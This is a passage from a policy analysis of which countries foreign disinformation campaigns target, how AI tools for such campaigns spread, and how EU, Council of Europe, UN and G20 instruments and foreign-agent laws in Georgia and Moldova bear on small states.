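None of these features depends on a small population. Ukraine has all three, and had more than 40 million people before the full-scale invasion. Size matters more for how well a country copes once a campaign is under way.

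### Whom do foreign campaigns target?

The EEAS's list of the 15 countries targeted most often in the incidents it recorded in 2025 supports this view. Ukraine came first with 112 incidents, followed by France with 107 and Moldova with 94. Spain and Italy came last with 11 each. Only Moldova, Armenia and Belgium have fewer than 15 million people, although well over half of the world's states are that small. Each also has an obvious reason for being on the list, since Russia opposes Moldova's and Armenia's turn towards the EU, and Belgium hosts the headquarters of the EU and NATO.

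Within the list, population and incidents are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.04 (it would be 1 if larger countries always had more incidents and −1 if they always had fewer). But the list includes only the most-targeted countries, so it can't show the pattern for the whole world, and it has the same gaps as the EEAS's coverage.

Nobody knows how much those gaps leave out. Briffa and Hogenauer (2025) note that states with under a million people make up almost 20% of the world's sovereign states, but researchers often leave them out, partly for lack of data. None of them is among the EEAS's 15, either because few campaigns target them or because few people are looking for such campaigns.

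In 2024, Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, rated Taiwan the country most affected by disinformation for the eleventh year running, followed by Latvia and Palestine, according to Taipei Times (2024). Taipei Times (2019) gives a longer list from an earlier year: Taiwan, Latvia, Bahrain, Qatar, Hungary, Yemen, Kosovo and Syria.

Five of those eight have fewer than 10 million people, but so do about half of the world's countries, so chance alone would produce almost as many. Conflict or a hostile neighbour is a far more common link, shared by all but Hungary. China claims Taiwan, Serbia claims Kosovo, and outside powers had taken sides in the wars in Yemen and Syria. Bahrain had joined a boycott of Qatar in 2017, in a crisis that began when hackers planted false quotations from Qatar's emir on its state news agency. Latvia has a hostile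 neighbour in Russia.

V-Dem relies mostly on scores from country experts and does not count incidents. It uses several experts per country to limit the influence of any one of them. The experts may still give higher scores to conflicts that are often in the news. None of V-Dem's top three countries in 2024 is among the EEAS's 15 for 2025, so the two sources measure different things.

The closest thing to a direct test of whether a country's size matters is Santos Okholm's *Conditions of subversive reach* (2025), which studied 493 public Facebook groups of far-right, conspiracy-minded and similar fringe communities in ten Western European countries. It measured how often the groups shared links to the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in the three months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In France, Germany and Italy, about 40% of the groups shared such links more than once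 a week on average, compared with about 10% in the other seven countries.

Language does not explain the difference. RT and Sputnik published in Spanish, but few of their links appeared in the Spanish groups. Austrians can read the German versions, and Austria had the second-largest number of groups, yet the outlets reached far fewer groups there than in Germany. Santos Okholm attributes the difference to Russia concentrating on the large powers that can resist it. If so, cheap translation alone will not bring Russian campaigns to small countries that Moscow considers unimportant.

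The study has limitations. It included only two groups from Denmark and one from Belgium. It compared one factor at a time, and the outlets also did better in countries with more political hostility and stronger populist parties, which again included France and Italy. It could not include Eastern Europe, which has most of the small states that Russia prioritises. It also predates the wide use of generative AI.

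The evidence so far suggests that a dispute with a great power predicts who is targeted better than size does. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether size still matters after accounting for such disputes. *Regime characteristics and online government disinformation* (Hunter, 2026) shows that research across many countries is possible. It covers 158 states from 2000 to 2020, but it examines which governments spread disinformation abroad, not whom they target. A study of targets would need data on pairs of countries, including their disputes, their populations and whether they share a language. It would also need to measure how closely anyone was monitoring each target, since large countries might otherwise appear to be targeted more only because they have more researchers.

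## What can international AI governance do about the spread of these tools?

A dispute with a powerful neighbour is a better predictor of being targeted than a state's size, and a small state cannot change its neighbours. Other governments might still be able to limit the tools that neighbour uses. Many already restrict sales of missile parts and nuclear material, and some want similar limits on advanced AI. But influence operations rarely need advanced AI, so controls on the most powerful models may do little to protect a country like Moldova.

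### How an ability spreads

Developers train AI models with large amounts of computing power, or compute, and its price largely decides who can build what. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the price of a given ability keeps falling. Chips do more calculations per dollar each year, and better algorithms need fewer calculations for the same result. In their notation,

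*p* = f_a(f_h(*i*))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on compute, f_h converts the money into calculations, f_a converts the calculations into performance, and *p* is the performance of the finished model.

Both functions improve over time, so a given level of performance gets cheaper and more people can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A given budget also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect, and this keeps the biggest spenders ahead. A new ability appears first in the models of a few rich companies, and smaller firms and individuals can reproduce it later.

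The cost of training an AI model can fall steeply. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that better algorithms halve the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. If both rates held for language models, matching a model that cost $100 million in 2023, as GPT-4 reportedly did, would cost about $2.2 million three years later. The rate for images may not hold for text, but few propagandists need to train a model, because some developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. Developers cannot withdraw copies that others have already downloaded.

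Rich developers keep their advantage only while a better model is also more useful. Software that reads handwritten digits has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much by improving it. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Short political texts seem to be close to one. GPT-3 wrote propaganda about as persuasive as real propaganda, and models trained with far more compute have since been only slightly more persuasive. Near a ceiling, attackers catch up, and defenders gain little from a better model.

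Other parts of a campaign may have more room to improve. Software that could run thousands of personas without supervision, or hold a natural phone conversation in Georgian, would be an advance on what most operators use. Pilz and colleagues also point out that a small lead can bring large rewards where rivals compete for a fixed amount of audience attention. This would favour China, which has strong models of its own, more than Russia.

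### Controls on chips, models and accounts

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and Russia. These controls make it harder to train the largest models, but Olejnik's political characters ran on a laptop. Russian operators use tools from the open market, and Chinese operators have their own. Hanhijärvi writes that cooperation with China could become an important source of AI for Russia. Chip controls might matter more against operators trying to run 100,000 personas around the clock, which takes far more computing power than writing articles.

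Limits on open-weight models come too late to stop the spread of tools that write ordinary text. Anyone who downloaded a good enough model last year still has it, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish strong models that American or European limits would not cover. For abilities that have not yet spread, Pilz and colleagues argue that governments can prepare in the time between a leading company's discovery of a harmful ability and its wider spread. A limit on release can delay that spread but not prevent it.

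AI companies can monitor only the models they host, but this monitoring has exposed campaigns such as Russia's fake research centre in Latin America. The EU gives companies some reason to monitor, through a code of practice for general-purpose AI that they sign voluntarily. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the EU's AI Office said at a July 2026 meeting that studying how people use a model can count as monitoring under the code.

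The country under attack may never hear what a company finds. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but its definition mainly covers deaths, damage, disrupted infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. A campaign using a few hundred fake Moldovan commenters would probably not qualify. A duty to warn the targeted government would add little work for companies and would help states with small intelligence services. It would need limits, though, since some governments would want the names of users who criticise them.

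### What should governments restrict?

Supporters of restricting the release of model parameters point out that release cannot be undone. An attacker who has the parameters can remove the safeguards, as somebody had done with the model that performed worst in the NATO centre's tests. An attacker can also train the model to persuade. In the British persuasion experiments, such training made a small model as persuasive as a far larger one. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of restricting abilities that strongly favour attackers. Their main example is biotechnology, though they also list targeted disinformation among the risks.

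The opposing view is that small states need open models more than their attackers do. Taiwan's government built TAIDE, a model for traditional Chinese, on Meta's open-weight Llama. In 2025 the Latvian company Tilde released an open model designed for smaller European languages, which commercial developers have little reason to prioritise. A ministry can run such a model on its own servers, so it doesn't have to send sensitive documents to an outside provider, and no foreign company can withdraw the service.

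The disagreement is over who would lose more from a restriction. Russia can use older models or Chinese ones, or sign up for a commercial chatbot under a false name, while a Latvian fact-checker would probably respect the rules. So for text, restricting release would probably hurt small states more than it protected them. The case for delaying release is stronger for abilities that attackers cannot yet get elsewhere, such as software that runs a whole network of personas.

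Others would target distribution and money rather than the models. This fits the evidence that AI has done little to reduce the cost of reaching an audience or hiring local organisers. The EU's rules on political advertising, in full effect since October 2025, ban non-EU sponsors from buying political advertisements in the three months before a vote. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU, which also deprived honest parties of a cheap way to reach voters. Rules on advertising and payments also miss campaigns that pay nobody in the target country, such as the Pravda websites.

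The remaining proposal is to give defenders new models before everyone else. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their advantage to build defensive tools, including automated detection of disinformation. Even near a performance ceiling, these developers could run more copies of a model than an attacker can afford.

Early access to new models is of little use to an agency of 29 people who are already busy. A shared team would probably help more by testing each model in Romanian, Armenian and other small languages, then telling governments which fakes to expect. A head start of a few months could be enough to prepare for one election.

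### Seven instruments and their legal force

Governments have already adopted or proposed several rules and forums that bear on these campaigns. They differ greatly in legal force.

| Instrument | Legal status in December 2026 | What a small state outside the EU gets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, labelling duties | Binding law, in effect since August 2026 | Marks on content, if companies apply them worldwide |
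| Digital Services Act | Binding EU law on platforms | A chance to report problems to the European Commission |
| European Democracy Shield | EU strategy from November 2025, not a law | A place in a shared centre, for candidate countries |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Treaty that binds only states that ratify it | Legal duties to protect democratic debate, if it joins |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue on AI | Set up by a General Assembly resolution, no binding rules | Shared evidence and a seat in the discussion |
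| Forum of Small States' AI playbook | Voluntary guidance from 2024 | Advice from similar countries |
| Manchester Compact | British proposal from November 2026 | Possible help from British experts |

Taiwan can use few of these because it belongs to neither the UN nor the Council of Europe. States whose status is most contested therefore have the least access to the institutions that discuss the problem.

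The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to put machine-readable marks in AI-made content. People and organisations that deploy these systems must disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that no human has reviewed, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026). Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking output. Fines for companies can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026).

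A covert operator will not label a deepfake, so a small state benefits mainly from the marks that AI providers embed in their tools' output. Some providers apply these marks outside the EU too. *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced its invisible text watermark worldwide. A Moldovan newsroom could therefore benefit from the EU AI Act even though it does not apply in Moldova.

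Kovalchuk also notes that taking a screenshot or converting a file can erase the record of the file's origin, that the Act cannot directly deter Russia or China, and that it has almost no practical reach over someone who runs a modified open-weight model on private machines.

A separate part of the Act has banned harmful AI-based manipulation since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. That ban could matter if a company sold a manipulative chatbot in Europe, but it is much harder to enforce against an unknown operator in Moscow.

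*The Digital Services Act (DSA)* regulates platforms, which makes it more relevant to how campaigns reach people. Its strictest duties, which include assessing risks to elections, apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Telegram, which Ilan Shor's network used in Moldova, put its EU audience at about 41 million in early 2024, just below the threshold.

According to Ciobanu's *#EUexplained. Digital Services Act (DSA)*, Moldova has no equivalent law yet. The government was drafting one in spring 2026, but for domestic platforms. When Moldovan officials find a disinformation campaign on a global platform, their communications regulator notifies the European Commission, which alerts the company and later reports back. The Commission can press the company harder than Moldova could alone, but a campaign in the last week before a vote may be over before the answer arrives.

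A candidate country that copies the DSA may also lack the staff to apply it, and a new regulator adds a fixed cost for a small administration. Kovacikova (2026), in *Building a Functional DSA Framework in Albania*, warns that alignment could exist only on paper unless the country prepares its institutions early and decides who is responsible for what.

EU members have stronger rights under the DSA, but enforcement is slow for them too. In December 2024 the Commission opened its case against TikTok over Romania's annulled election. In October 2026 it was still asking the company for evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). Romania had held its repeat election 17 months earlier. Two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the Commission's slowness "a danger to democracy", according to Romania Insider's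 *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026).

Part of the delay comes from a hard legal question about how much care a platform must take over election risks. DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* notes that nobody has settled it. The campaign group Global Witness found that TikTok's main feed strongly favoured Călin Georgescu over Elena Lasconi, whom he would have faced in the run-off, but the paper notes that ordinary users' behaviour could explain some of the gap. Even without a ruling, the case has led TikTok to take steps to detect and label political accounts better and to assign 120 experts to Romania's elections.

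The European Commission presented its European Democracy Shield strategy in November 2025. The main new body is a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where EU members and candidate countries can pool warnings and expertise. This is useful to Moldova, which cannot trace large networks alone. Because the Shield is a strategy, it gives nobody new powers over platforms, so its value depends on the money and staff that governments commit.

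*The Council of Europe's AI convention.* The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its convention obliges members to protect democratic processes from misuse of AI, including people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. Moldova and Georgia signed on the first day, in September 2024. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and it had not met this requirement by the end of 2025.

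The convention also does not cover national security activities, and it lets each government choose how to apply it to private companies. Russia, which the organisation expelled in 2022, has no duties under it. A small state would mostly gain a legal standard to hold its own government and its partners to.

The UN General Assembly created a panel on AI and a dialogue on AI governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and summarise the evidence on AI without recommending policy. The dialogue is a yearly meeting of governments and other groups. Neither can order a company to do anything, but a small state could ask the panel to study languages and countries that researchers have neglected.

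*The small states' playbook.* In September 2024, Singapore and Rwanda launched the AI playbook of the Forum of Small States, an informal UN group that Singapore founded in 1992. The playbook gives examples of how members with few resources adopt and regulate AI. It is the only one of the seven written by and for small states. Because it is advice, it can save a ministry time but cannot change what a platform or a foreign power does.

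*The Manchester Compact.* Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on four safeguards for AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists them as human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good and stays "out of the hands of bad actors". The announcement does not mention elections, and the last safeguard is the closest it comes to addressing influence operations.

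Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The offer concerns the safety of the most powerful systems, but it could help small states if the institute also tested how well models write and persuade in those states' languages. The incident reports that Burnham wants from developers would also help if they covered covert political campaigns and reached the targeted governments.

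### Who writes the rules?

No small state belongs to the G20 in its own right, and the least populous member country, Australia, has about 28 million people. Smaller states take part only through the European Union and the African Union, or as guests. If the G20 agrees on the Manchester Compact, most small states will have to decide whether to adopt a text that others negotiated.

Small states have more weight in the UN. The Forum of Small States has 108 members, more than half of the General Assembly. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Small states can therefore win a vote, but they cannot make the countries that host the main AI companies act on the result.

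The EU gives its small members influence over binding rules. Malta has one member of the European Parliament for about 95,000 residents, while Germany has one for about 870,000. Christel Schaldemose, from Denmark, a country of about six million, led the Parliament's negotiations on the Digital Services Act. Moldova and Albania, as candidates for membership, must adopt the same laws without a vote on them. International IDEA's *Navigating the European Union's Digital Regulatory Framework* argues that the EU could learn from candidate countries' frontline experience, but so far these countries have mostly adopted EU rules rather than shaped them.

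Votes matter less when a few companies elsewhere own the technology. Five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% a year earlier, according to Kaye's *Britain must shape AI future*. In that article, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, warns that even Britain could find itself at the "mercy and whim" of a future shaped elsewhere. Small states have even less bargaining power than Britain.

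American policy is the largest obstacle to a binding agreement. On 19 November 2026 President Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Deccan Herald reports that the United States had already rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies, while India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact. The G20 did agree on AI in September 2026, with the United States in the chair, but its *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) concentrates on productivity, competitiveness and growth.

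Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain's plan needs the support of both the United States and China. Their support matters less for influence operations than for powerful AI in general, because the platforms and payment systems that campaigns use also operate in Europe, where the EU can regulate them on its own. China's signature on an agreement about influence operations would do little unless somebody could check whether its contractors had stopped, since a state can deny any connection with a fake account.

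Britain plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger domestic oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 talks stall, smaller countries that hoped to copy a British law will not have one to use as a model.

The EU can act alone but has to withstand American pressure. When the Commission imposed its first DSA penalty, a fine on X, in December 2025, the US government sharply criticised Europe's treatment of American platforms, according to heise's *DSA Proceedings*. Later that month Washington barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the United States. A small state that relies on American security guarantees would find such pressure much harder to resist, which is a good reason for Moldova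 to send its complaints through Brussels.

### Can governments turn these rules on their critics?

Georgia shows how a government can use the language of foreign interference against its own citizens. In May 2024 its parliament passed a law on "transparency of foreign influence", which requires media outlets and civil society groups that receive more than 20% of their income from abroad to register as organisations serving a foreign power. The government said voters had a right to know who paid for political activity. But many of the groups affected monitored elections and exposed Russian propaganda, and they had few large donors at home. The Venice Commission urged Georgia to repeal the law.

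Supporters of anti-interference rules reply that Georgia's law punishes foreign funding when it should punish deception. The EU's definition of foreign information manipulation depends on deceptive and coordinated behaviour, whoever pays for it. An organisation that publishes its donors and signs its own reports is not deceiving anyone, unlike an office that runs a hundred fake citizens. Rules against fake accounts, hidden payments and impersonation would not have affected Georgia's election monitors.

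That is a good test for drafting a law, but it protects people less when a government controls the investigators and the courts. Officials can call a real protest group "coordinated" because its members post the same slogan. Even a government with better intentions can overreach, as Moldova did when it blocked websites without a judge's approval. The most important safeguards are therefore procedural: published evidence, a decision by an independent court and an appeal that ends before the vote.

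Outside review is a further, though slow, check. *The Rule of Law and Media Freedom Moldova Shadow Report 2026* (2026) measures Moldova's rules against Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The European Court of Human Rights can enforce the convention against Moldova and Georgia, but it took about nine years to rule, in 2022, that Russia's "foreign agents" law had violated the rights of 73 organisations. The EU can move faster with candidate countries. In June 2024 its leaders declared that Georgia's accession process had effectively halted, partly because of Georgia's new law on foreign influence. Georgia's government kept that law and added a harsher one in 2025, with prison sentences of up to five years.
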